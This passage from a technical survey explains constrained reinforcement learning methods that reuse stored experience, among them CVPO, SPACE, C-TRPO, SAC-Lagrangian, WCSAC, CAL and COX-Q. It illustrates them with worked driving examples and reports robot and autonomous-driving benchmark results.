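| Setting | Total reward | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.6 | 45,238 |
| Batch of 2,000 | 17.1 | 85,211 |
| Batch of 10,000 | 14.6 | 27,951 |
| Buffer of 20,000 | 14.9 | 52,788 |
| Buffer of 100,000 | 15.1 | 45,731 |

Batch size had the largest effect. Kim and Oh attribute this to more accurate update directions, which let the robot reduce its cost early in training. Doubling the buffer to 100,000 steps made almost no difference, so data up to 100 updates old did no visible harm on this task.

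The real-world test used Jackal, a wheeled robot with a laser range sensor. Kim and Oh trained it in a simulator with eight randomly placed obstacles, then ran it on a real course without further training. An episode counted as a failure if the robot came within 0.2 m of an obstacle. Over ten episodes, off-policy TRC with the CVaR limit and on-policy TRC both had no failures or violations, while CPO had a failure. The two other CVaR methods had learned to stand still in the simulator, so Kim and Oh did not test them on the course.

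The test is small, and even a robot that fails in 26% of episodes would have about a 5% chance of completing ten without a failure. The result suggests that reusing data didn't make the robot less safe, but not that it made the robot safer, because on-policy TRC also had a perfect record.

An algorithm can also keep the policy that collects new data close to the policy being trained. Off-policy methods often collect data with a policy that explores more than the one they are training. In the method of Li and colleagues, the exploring policy shifts its average action towards higher estimated reward, but stays within a KL distance δ of the learned policy. For a Gaussian policy with a one-dimensional action, the largest shift is √(2δ) standard deviations.

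Suppose the learned policy aims for 25 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and δ = 0.5. The explorer may then aim for up to 26 m/s. But if each extra metre per second adds 0.5 to the expected cost and the unused cost allowance is 0.1, it may aim for at most 25.2 m/s. The algorithm also reduces δ when the average cost in recent data exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not control the cost effectively while the cost critic is inaccurate, especially early in training.

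### The current policy, in two steps

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) keeps the current policy as its reference but separates the choice of action probabilities from the training of the network. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute a target distribution q for each stored state in a batch, and then train the network to imitate it. The target is

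q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp[(Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/η]

Q_r and Q_c are the action values for reward and cost. The multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, and the temperature η controls how far q moves from the old policy. FOCOPS has a target of the same form, but it fixes η and adjusts λ gradually, while CVPO recomputes both for each batch.

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow van and can overtake at once, wait for a larger gap, or stay behind. The old policy chooses these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their reward values are 10, 6 and 4, and their cost values are 8, 2 and 0. With λ = 1 and η = 4, the exponential factors are e^0.5, e^1 and e^1. Multiplying these by the old probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives q ≈ (0.38, 0.37, 0.25). The table shows how q depends on λ and η.

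| λ | η | Overtake | Wait | Stay | Expected reward | Expected cost | KL(q‖π_old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A higher penalty makes the target policy less likely to overtake. A lower temperature makes the target policy respond more strongly to the same values, which moves it further from the old policy.

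The designer sets the cost limit d and a KL limit ε₂, and the algorithm finds λ and η by minimising

λd + ηε₂ + η E_s[ln E_{π_old}[exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η)]]

over non-negative values. This problem is convex, has only two unknowns and usually has a single solution. If both limits restrict the target, the expected cost equals d at the solution and the KL divergence equals ε₂. In the example, d = 3.77 and ε₂ = 0.030 would give λ = 1 and η = 4. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the algorithm samples a set of actions in each state and calculates q for those.

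The second step is ordinary supervised learning. It maximises E_q[ln π_θ(a|s)] while keeping KL(π_old‖π_θ) below a second limit, ε.

CVPO suits replay because it needs no importance weights. It takes states from the buffer, samples new actions in them and uses the critics to estimate the expected return and cost of those actions. If the old policy rarely overtook the van, this does not bias q directly, but the cost critic has few examples of overtaking to learn from. The state mismatch also remains, because the cost limit applies to an average over stored states.

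A limit on the cost of a whole drive must be converted into a limit on Q_c in a single state. Liu and colleagues do this by assuming that violations are equally likely at every step. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes a limit of 2.5 on Q_c. The assumption is poor for a car that faces most of its danger at one junction.

CVPO's second step doesn't check the cost, and the network can miss its target. CVPO's worst-case bound is therefore slightly looser than CPO's. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, it allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 543 times the largest average cost advantage, compared with 443 times for CPO with the same KL limit. The proof also assumes that states come from the current policy, so it does not cover the version with a replay buffer.

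Separate KL limits make it easier to recover from a bad fit. If the old policy was safe and ε is smaller than ε₂, the next target distribution can still meet the cost limit however badly the network was fitted, because the old policy is at most ε away and so lies inside the larger region. For Gaussian policies and small regions, Liu and colleagues prove that this holds after two bad fits in a row if ε is below ε₂/8. With ε₂ = 0.1, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.1 for one bad fit and below 0.0125 for two.

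### How CVPO compared with other methods

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five navigation tasks with simulated point and car robots, using ten seeds. The off-policy baselines were the standard methods SAC, TD3 and DDPG, each with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. CVPO kept to the cost limit better than all three while earning a high reward. All four methods used critics of the same size, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the policy update.

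The on-policy baselines, CPO and versions of TRPO and PPO with multipliers, needed far more data than CVPO, and CPO exceeded the limit in the goal and button tasks. Training with CVPO led to 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations for the same reward. The paper's claim of up to 1,000 times better sample efficiency refers to these violations, not to the number of steps.

After training, CVPO's cost was below the limit in at least three quarters of the measurements. Liu and colleagues conclude that it satisfies the limit in each state, not only on average. The method as they define it does not ensure this, because it uses one λ for the whole batch and limits the batch's average cost. A cost critic that overestimates costs would produce the same result.

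The tasks were easier than the standard versions. To save computing time, the researchers shortened the episodes and lengthened each simulated time step, and they fixed the positions of goals and obstacles in the goal tasks. CVPO is also slow to compute because it samples many actions per state and solves an optimisation problem for each batch.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced CAL, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and uses cautious cost estimates. When data were scarce, CAL did significantly better than CVPO and two other off-policy methods on every task. Replay can therefore work with a cost limit without a two-step update.

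The two-step update can also train one network to drive under several cost limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the policy the cost limit as an input, and the first step can compute a target for any limit.

### A baseline policy that may break the limit

A designer may already have a policy from human demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) uses such a policy, called the baseline, as a second reference in a method named SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration). SPACE empties its data store after every update, so it does not replay old experience, but the baseline gives it another way to benefit from earlier learning. The baseline may be poor at the new task and may break the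 cost limit, so copying it could be unsafe.

In each round, SPACE takes a TRPO step to increase reward, then moves to the nearest policy within a distance h of the baseline, and then to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. The distance is the discounted sum of the KL divergences from the baseline over a drive.

The two-parameter example from the discussion of CPO illustrates the steps. The unused cost allowance is 0.05, and only the first parameter affects cost. Suppose staying near the baseline means raising the second parameter by no more than 0.10. The reward step goes to (0.12, 0.16), the baseline step then goes to (0.12, 0.10), and the safety step ends at (0.05, 0.10). The predicted gain in reward is 0.55, compared with 0.79 without the baseline, so the baseline is useful only if it guides the policy towards good behaviour that the reward gradient does not yet point towards.

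The order of the steps matters when the baseline is unsafe, because moving towards it can raise the cost. The paper's closed formula for the combined update ignores this because it calculates the safety correction from the point before that move. Suppose the baseline requires the first parameter to rise by at least 0.20. Taking the three steps separately would bring the first parameter to 0.05, which is the cost limit. The formula gives 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.13, which is 0.08 over the limit.

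SPACE starts with a small h and increases it when the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous round:

h_{k+1} = h_k + v(J_C(π_k) − d)²

A rising cost may mean that no safe policy lies within h of the baseline, and a falling return may mean that staying close to the baseline is limiting the learner. In both cases, a larger h lets the policy move further from the baseline. Yang, Rosca and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region around the baseline overlap with the safe set, but they don't guarantee that the region will contain the best safe policy.

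SPACE was tested on five tasks, with five runs each. Two were the Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments. In the third, the agent controlled traffic lights, which could stay red for at most 7 seconds. In the fourth, it controlled automated vehicles at a bottleneck and could not hold human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. In the fifth, a racing game, it could brake at most five times. The competing methods were projection-based CPO without a baseline policy, and versions of CPO and projection-based CPO whose objective included the distance from the baseline policy, with a fixed or fading weight.

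SPACE was the only method that met the limits in every case, and it met them at least twice as fast as the others. On average, it had ten times fewer violations and 40% more reward. On the traffic-light task, its final reward was lower than that of some competitors, but those competitors did not meet the limit.

The baseline policy in the racing task came from human driving and earned very little reward. SPACE moved towards it early in training and away from it later. In the Circle and Gather tasks, a baseline with high reward and excessive cost gave faster progress at first, while a cautious baseline with almost no cost gave faster progress later. SPACE stayed within the cost limit with both baselines.

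Obtaining a baseline policy can also take data. In the bottleneck task, the baseline had already been trained with projection-based CPO, a method that SPACE then outperformed. A fair count of the data SPACE used would include the data used to train that baseline.

### A distance that depends on cost

Another option is to keep the current policy as the reference and change the measure of distance. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) does this in C-TRPO, a constrained version of TRPO, by adding a term to the KL divergence that grows as a policy's predicted cost approaches the limit and is infinite beyond it. A trust region of any finite size then contains only policies that the algorithm predicts to be safe, so the update needs no separate cost constraint.

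In the version used in the experiments, the extra term changes the matrix H to H + (β/slack) bbᵀ, where slack is the unused cost allowance, b is the cost gradient and β sets the strength of the effect. In the two-parameter example, with a slack of 0.05 and β = 1, the entry of H for the first parameter rises from 1 to 21. C-TRPO's step is about (0.007, 0.197), compared with (0.05, 0.194) for CPO. It gains 0.81 in predicted reward instead of 0.92, but uses only a seventh of the slack. The limit affects CPO's step only if the step would otherwise cross it, while C-TRPO reduces movement towards the limit earlier. As β approaches zero, the two updates become the same.

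The exact version of the method never exceeds the cost limit if it starts from a safe policy. The practical version can exceed it because it has to estimate the slack and the cost advantages. When that happens, training ignores reward and reduces cost until the cost is at most 80% of the limit, so with a limit of 25, normal training resumes at 20. The gap between the two thresholds, known as hysteresis, stops the policy from getting stuck at the limit.

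Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Its return was close to the best methods', and its final average cost was under the limit, unlike CPO's and CUP's. They also measured cost regret, the total amount by which the expected cost exceeded the limit during training. C-TRPO had notably lower regret than the other high-return methods. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower regret but earned less reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the new distance accounts for part of the improvement.

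C-TRPO's regret on an ant robot rose with the amount of noise added to the cost estimates. This sensitivity would matter in a version with replay because, with the mixed buffer from the truck example, C-TRPO would build a trust region around an unsafe policy and treat every policy in it as safe.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to PPO. It adds a term to PPO's objective so that training approximately follows a central path, which is a route to the solution through the interior of the allowed set. In small simulations with one cost limit per task, the method kept closer to the limits than earlier PPO methods with penalties or multipliers. It does not yet have theoretical guarantees.

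### Choosing the reference and the size of the region

The methods differ in which reference policy they stay close to and in how they use old data. ACER, which has no cost limit, is included for comparison.

| Method | Stays close to | Old drives in the policy update | How the cost limit enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | The current policy | No | A constraint on the step |
| ACER | A running average of past policies | Yes | It doesn't |
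| Off-policy TRC | The current policy, more tightly if the buffer is far away | Yes, but not for the current cost | A constraint on CVaR |
| CVPO | The current policy, in both steps | Yes | The target distribution |
| SPACE | The current policy and a given baseline | No | A final projection |
| C-TRPO | The current policy | No | The distance itself |

A small trust region slows both learning and recovery from constraint violations. In the truck example, the car has to reduce its probability of overtaking from 0.6 to about 0.43 to meet the cost limit. The number of updates this takes depends on the KL limit.

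| KL limit per update | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.000003 | about 140 |

The last row shows the limit that off-policy TRC would set if every stored drive came from the old policy. In practice, new drives would replace the old ones within about 50 updates, and the trust region would grow as they did. Some of the delay is still unnecessary. If the car overtook less often, it would move back towards the policy that filled the buffer, and the stored drives would predict its cost more reliably. But the rule in off-policy TRC depends only on the size of the step, so it restricts a step towards that policy as much as a step away from it.

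Recovery is harder with several cost limits, because a step that reduces one cost can raise another. Kim and colleagues therefore look for the shortest step that reduces every violated cost and keeps the others within their limits, and they shorten it if it leaves the trust region. They prove that repeating this leads to a safe policy in a finite number of updates if the constraints are convex and the trust region is small enough. On walking robots with several limits, their method satisfied all of them in about half as many steps as the next best method.

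If the trust region is too large, the data no longer match the new policy's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL limit from the second step of CVPO, the car robot exceeded the cost limit on the task with moving obstacles. On two other tasks the reward fell, which they attribute to the network overfitting the current batch and exploring less. A large region can also make records of unsafe states useless. The method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* stores such states and adds an extra cost for going near them. It uses a trust region to keep the new policy in the part of the environment that the stored states cover.

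The main danger with a poor baseline is staying close to it for too long. When Yang, Rosca and colleagues kept h fixed, SPACE settled at a lower reward. On the Circle task, letting h grow gave 2.3 times as much reward. The methods that added a fixed preference for the baseline to the objective also failed to improve their reward and had more constraint violations.

None of these experiments varies only the reference policy, so they can't show which reference is best. For a method that relies on a replay buffer, the distance used in off-policy TRC has the clearest justification, because it measures how well the stored data match the policy.

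RECPO could easily use that distance, because averaging ln[μ(a|s)/π(a|s)] over its stored actions estimates K. If the probability of overtaking rises from 0.34 to 0.44 over six epochs, K is about 0.007, and the rule would reduce a KL limit of 0.01 to about 0.004. RECPO would then take smaller steps, but its estimate of the current cost would still be too low.

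## Learning the cost from the replay buffer

The trust-region methods limit how far a new policy can move, so that the recorded drives still predict its cost. A second family of methods trains two critics on the replay buffer, one for reward and one for cost, and trains the policy to choose actions that both critics rate well. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost relative to reward. These methods need no importance weights and can train on very old data, but their safety depends on the cost critic being accurate.

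### One update of SAC-Lagrangian

The usual starting point is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method from 2018 that rewards the policy for randomness in its actions so that it keeps exploring. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier λ. The car stores each step it drives. The algorithm then draws a batch of stored steps and makes three changes.

First it trains the critics. For a stored step with state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′, the targets are:

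y_r = r + γ[min(Q_r1(s′, a′), Q_r2(s′, a′)) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

y_c = c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

The current policy chooses a new action a′ in the stored next state. The α term is the bonus for randomness. SAC uses two reward critics and takes the lower value, because a policy trained to maximise predicted value tends to favour actions whose value is overestimated. The critics on the right-hand side are slowly updated copies of the ones in training, which keeps the targets steady. Suppose a stored step had a cost of 1 for a short gap, and the cost critic predicts 20 from the next state onwards. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, so training lowers an earlier prediction of 22 towards 20.8.

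Next the algorithm changes the policy to increase the average of

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)

over the stored states, with actions from the current policy. Suppose that driving at 27 m/s instead of 25 raises the predicted return from 50 to 54 and the predicted cost from 18 to 22. Leaving the bonus aside, the score rises from 41 to 43 if λ = 0.5, so the car speeds up. If λ = 1.5, it falls from 23 to 21 and the car stays slow.

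The last step adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q_c − d))

λ rises by 0.03 when the average predicted cost is 28, the limit is 25 and the learning rate η is 0.01. The OmniSafe documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the same rule for on-policy methods, but with the policy's expected cost J_C(π) in place of the critic's prediction. Since Q_c is a discounted sum from a single state, the designer must also convert a limit on the whole episode into a limit on Q_c, as in CVPO. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes a limit of 1 on Q_c.

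### What replaces the importance weights

As in CVPO, the cost critic takes the action as an input, so its predictions need no importance weights. In the truck example, the critic learns from the 100 old encounters that overtaking costs 4 and staying behind costs 0.5. The current policy overtakes with probability 0.6, so its predicted cost is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.6, which is correct. Later decisions need no weights either, because the critic's target uses the action that the current policy would take next.

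This is convenient, but every estimate now comes from a network. If the old policy overtook only twice, the critic's value for overtaking is little more than a guess, and the targets for earlier states then include that guess.

The state mismatch also remains. Suppose the true expected cost is 40 from states in dense traffic and 10 from states on an open road. If the current policy spends 60% of its time in dense traffic, its average cost is 28. If only 30% of the stored states come from dense traffic, the buffer's average cost is 19. With a limit of 25, λ falls when it should rise, even though the critic's estimate is correct for every state.

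### Why the predicted cost is too low

Suppose three target speeds all have a true cost of 20, and the critic's prediction for each is equally likely to be 5 too low or 5 too high, independently of the others. If the policy picks the speed with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will be 15 unless all three errors are positive, which has a probability of one in eight. The prediction for the chosen speed therefore averages 16.25, which is 3.75 below the true cost, even though the critic is unbiased for each speed individually.

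*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced CAL, applies this argument to SAC-Lagrangian. Whenever λ is above zero, the policy step favours actions with low predicted cost, which leads it to actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The underestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the bias can build up along the drive. Old data worsen the bias because they leave larger errors in the critic for the policy step to exploit.

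If the critic underestimates cost, its average prediction can fall below the limit while the policy's real cost is above it. λ then decreases, so the policy is penalised less for cost just when it is breaking the limit. The CAL paper tested this on two tasks by running each policy for 100 episodes and comparing its real discounted cost with the critic's prediction. The critic's predictions were far too low, and SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit.

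### A margin for bad luck: WCSAC

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC, 2021) replaces the expected cost with the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst drives. Its critic predicts both the mean and the variance of the cost, and the policy and multiplier use the same Gaussian formula as Kim and Oh's method. The formula adds about 1.75 standard deviations to the mean at a risk level of α = 0.1, but only about 0.2 at α = 0.9. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, prints the formula with Φ(α) in place of Φ⁻¹(α), which would nearly double the amount added at α = 0.1.

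The margin accounts for random variation between drives, so more data won't remove it. If half of all drives have a cost of 12 and half have a cost of 32, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 10. At α = 0.1 the estimate is 39.5, well above a limit of 25, even if the critic has learned the mean and standard deviation accurately. This makes sense if the designer wants to limit bad drives. The margin corrects underestimation only indirectly, because the same critic has to learn the variance. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises the later, quantile-based version of WCSAC because, if the critic underestimates the worst costs early in training, the multiplier it controls stays too low.

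*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) trained WCSAC three times on each of four walking robots, with α = 0.1 and the multiplier fixed at 5. The average cost of the worst tenth of test episodes stayed within the limit of 25 in every run for HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for Hopper or Walker2d.

### A margin for ignorance: CAL

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) trains several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and treats the spread of their estimates as a sign of uncertainty. It then estimates the cost as their mean plus k standard deviations, which is an upper confidence bound.

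Suppose three critics predict costs of 18, 22 and 26 against a limit of 25. Their mean is 22, which is under the limit. Their standard deviation is √((16 + 0 + 16)/3) ≈ 3.3, so with k = 1 the estimate is 25.3, which is over the limit, and the algorithm would raise the multiplier instead of lowering it. With CAL's usual setting of k = 0.5, the estimate is 23.6, which is under the limit.

If all three critics eventually estimate 22, the margin disappears. CAL's margin can therefore shrink with experience, while WCSAC's remains as long as the drives themselves vary. CAL still limits only the expected cost.

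CAL's second device makes the price respond at once. The policy step uses

λ̃ = max(0, λ + c(Q_UCB − d))

where Q_UCB is the average upper bound over the batch and c is a constant, 10 in most of the experiments. With λ = 2 and an upper bound of 25.3, the effective price is 5. If the bound falls to 24.9, the price drops to 1, and at 24.8 or below it is zero and the policy pursues reward alone. The plain multiplier would still be close to 2 in all these cases. This is the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation.

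Each device is meant to make the other more effective. The augmented Lagrangian stops the policy from oscillating across the limit, so the new data come from a narrow range of behaviour. The critics' estimates for that range agree sooner, which shrinks the margin and lets the policy move closer to the true limit. A proof that assumes continuous time supports the first step. It shows that if c is large enough, the combined speed of change of the policy and multiplier falls steadily near a local optimum.

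### How well CAL worked

The CAL researchers tested it on button-pressing and box-pushing tasks from Safety Gym and on walking robots with speed limits, using six seeds per task. When data were scarce, CAL beat the off-policy baselines WCSAC, CVPO and a version of SAC-Lagrangian with a more stable rule for the multiplier. CAL also roughly matched the best reward of five on-policy methods that trained for 5 million steps, none of which kept to the cost limit on every task. One of them, IPO, earned more reward than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks.

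Removing either device made CAL worse. With k = 0, it exceeded the limit much more often and never found a safe policy on two of the button tasks. With c = 0, its performance fluctuated severely. The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics generally lowered the cost, but the benefit was clear only on the hardest task tested.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, CAL made 20 updates for every step of driving on most tasks, more than the baselines make by default. The researchers tested the baselines with extra updates on two tasks and found that the baselines earned higher rewards but were no safer, so the difference in safety seems real. Second, the researchers ran WCSAC at α = 0.1, but *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) reports that WCSAC did best on both reward and cost at α = 0.9,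 where it is almost indifferent to risk. Its low returns in the CAL study may therefore partly reflect the setting.

An advertising platform has also tested CAL outside simulation, using it to bid for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The constraint was a target return on each advertiser's spending. The policy could change only once a week, so safety during each week depended on what it had learned from stored data. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 on a normalised scale, against 96 for the best baseline. Its violation rate of 17.3% was the lowest of the five methods (the highest was 23.1%), but would still be too high for a car.

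### When caution stops the learner

A margin on cost rules out some safe policies. In CAL's own tests, a large k lowered the return. The effect was more extreme in Kim and Oh's experiments, where two risk-averse methods learned to stand still.

A cautious estimate can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose three critics predict costs of 10, 22 and 34 for overtaking. The mean is 22, but with k = 1 the estimate is 31.8, so the car doesn't overtake. It then collects no data on overtaking, so the predictions stay far apart and the estimate stays high, even if the true cost is 22.

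COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses this by using a separate policy for each of the two jobs. The learned policy is cautious. The exploring policy, which collects the data, favours actions that might turn out better than expected, and the mean predicted cost limits how strongly it can favour them. In the example the mean is under 25, so the exploring policy can move towards overtaking and collect the data that settle the question.

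The earlier discussion of reference policies covered how far the explorer may move. The direction it moves in depends on the predicted cost. When the predicted cost is under the limit, the explorer follows the reward gradient g_r alone. (The paper's pseudocode differs from its text here and keeps the cost penalty.) When the predicted cost is over the limit, the explorer starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the cost gradient, and removes any part that would raise the cost or lower the reward.

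In this example, an action has two equally random components, acceleration and steering, with g_r = (3, 4) and g_c = (1, 0). The table shows how the direction depends on the multiplier.

| λ | g_r − λg_c | Problem | Direction used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | raises cost | (0, 4) |
| 5 | (−2, 4) | none | (−2, 4) |
| 10 | (−7, 4) | lowers reward | (−6.4, 4.8) |

The last row addresses over-caution. A very high multiplier would normally make the car give up reward for safety. COX-Q changes the direction of the step just enough that, to a first approximation, the reward stays the same while the cost falls.

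COX-Q's critics predict the whole distribution of future cost as a set of quantiles, which divide the possible outcomes into equally likely parts. The algorithm pools the quantiles from five critics, sorts them and drops the lowest few before computing the training target. For example, dropping the lowest of 18, 22 and 26 raises the mean from 22 to 24. This counters underestimation in the target, where it arises. However, Li and colleagues dropped cost quantiles only in the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, where costs are rare, dropping quantiles slowed learning, and they used a worst-case estimate like WCSAC's instead.

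### COX-Q on robots

Li and colleagues ran ten seeds on five navigation tasks and four walking robots with speed limits. The off-policy baselines were CAL, the quantile version of WCSAC, SAC-Lagrangian with two conservative cost critics, and ORAC, a 2025 method that explores optimistically without a bound on the cost of exploring. They also included several on-policy methods.

On the walking robots, COX-Q learned from far less data than the on-policy methods and reached high returns. Its test cost soon fell almost to zero, while its cost during data collection stayed near the limit. Each baseline exceeded the limit during data collection on at least one robot. The limit is uncertain because the text gives it as 5 per episode and the appendix gives it as 25.

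In navigation, with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q matched or beat the baselines' returns, with a clear lead on the three hardest tasks. Early in training, its cost predictions were too low, and the robot broke the limit in both training and testing. The predictions became accurate as training went on.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The quantile critics alone accounted for most of the gain in return. The exploration rule kept training costs under the limit for the walking robots but made almost no difference in navigation, where reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the main obstacle, and exploration matters less. They suggest replaying the costly steps more often.

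The comparison is not quite fair to CAL, because Li and colleagues cut its updates from 20 per step to one. They had a good reason, since with all-or-nothing costs the original setting soon made CAL too cautious. The speed-limit tasks in CAL's own paper used a cost based on the robot's speed at every step, which is much easier to learn from, so the learning speed reported there doesn't carry over to rare costs such as collisions.

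### COX-Q on the road

The driving tests used SMARTS, a simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. The agent set the car's acceleration and steering rate every quarter of a second. In one of the three scenarios, the car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway. In the other two, it had to turn left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights and then change lanes. One of these junctions was an intersection and the other was a T-junction. The agent received a reward for distance travelled and a reward of 30 for reaching the goal. It incurred a cost of 10 for colliding, leaving the road or breaking a serious traffic rule.

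Each method was trained once, for 512,000 steps, and then tested on 2,000 driving episodes. "Unsafe" in the table is the total of collisions, departures from the road and rule violations in those episodes. The ORAC version here uses COX-Q's quantile critics. PPO-PID is an on-policy method with a multiplier.

| Scenario | Measure | PPO-PID | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
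| Overtaking | Unsafe | 430 | 196 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| | Ran out of time | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Collisions and road departures in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Unsafe | 214 | 53 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| | Ran out of time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Collisions and road departures in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Unsafe | 289 | 81 | 36 | 33 | 21 |
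| | Ran out of time | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Collisions and road departures in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q has the best overall test record. ORAC was about as safe at overtaking, but it failed to finish 44% of those drives, which is the over-caution that COX-Q was designed to avoid. Chance in the test drives cannot explain the gap between CAL and COX-Q at overtaking, but it could explain the gap at the intersection (14 against 24). Each method was trained only once, so luck in training could also account for some of the other differences.

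CAL had fewer accidents than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, and COX-Q had 52% more at the intersection. Exploring for a better final policy still caused some crashes. All four off-policy methods had fewer training accidents than the on-policy method, which supports the safety argument for replay.

None of the methods stayed within the cost limit. Li and colleagues set it at 0.01 per drive so that the car would always exceed it and keep reducing its cost. With a cost of 10 per accident, 0.01 allows one unsafe drive in 1,000. COX-Q had 7 unsafe drives per 1,000 at the intersection, about 10 at the T-junction and about 50 when overtaking. Some of the overtaking crashes were hard to avoid, because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

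The researchers also describe cost designs that failed. When a collision had a higher cost than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road to avoid collisions. Adding a cost for a short time to collision sped up early learning but gave a worse final policy. If an episode continued after an accident, the buffer filled with useless records of a car sitting off the road.

### Rewards and costs pull the critic in different directions

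SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC, CAL and COX-Q all update the policy by following the critics' gradients towards actions with better estimated values. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) argue that this step is itself a problem when a task has both incentives and costs, because errors in the critic affect the two unequally. If the agent finds early on that avoiding obstacles is easier than reaching goals, it may focus on avoiding obstacles and neglect the goals.

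They first tested agents that received one combined reward, with a fixed penalty for touching obstacles, in 24 versions of Safety Gym with five runs each. SAC and TD3, a similar method, usually earned high reward only when they almost ignored cost, and in most other cases they gave cost too much weight. In every task with a point or car robot, their critics underestimated the total return, which is the opposite of SAC-Lagrangian's error. A plausible cause is that taking the lower of two critics' estimates protects against overestimated rewards but also exaggerates any penalties included in the reward.

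The proposed method, OPAC², samples an action and makes it more likely if its advantage is positive. It never searches for the action with the best predicted value, so it is less able to exploit prediction errors. It draws old states from the buffer but samples new actions in them, and it uses no importance weights. It earned higher returns than SAC and TD3, even when those two periodically reset their networks to reduce the influence of early training. It did worse than SAC on ten tasks without competing rewards and costs, so its benefit is specific to problems where they compete.

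The version of OPAC² with a cost limit has separate critics for reward and cost, and it sets the multiplier using only the average cost of the latest epoch. All the constrained methods reached the cost target, and OPAC² achieved the highest reward in every task. It needed roughly a fiftieth of the data that on-policy methods had used in earlier published results.

The simplest protection against a biased cost critic is to set the multiplier from the measured costs of recent episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the bias was large enough to prevent safe policies from emerging, and that SAC's usual remedies didn't help. Setting the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode did help, provided the learning rate was low. The critic then only has to rank actions by cost, because the overall level of cost is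 measured directly. However, the cost of a single episode is a noisy measure, and the policy still favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

### Setting the multiplier

Even with accurate costs, the multiplier λ is hard to adjust. According to OmniSafe, a high initial value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a low initial value or learning rate can lead to constraint violations. COX-Q used an initial λ of 1 for walking and driving but 0.001 for navigation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that off-policy Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the learning rate, and that swings in λ visibly disturbed learning.

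The swings occur because the update rule adds up past violations. If the cost has been over the limit for 20 rounds and then returns to it, λ is at its peak and starts to fall only once the cost drops below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) instead updates λ with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering. The controller adds a term for the present violation, which vanishes as soon as the violation does, and a term for how fast the cost is changing. This reduced the overshoot in the paper's experiments. CAL's augmented Lagrangian works much like the first of these terms.

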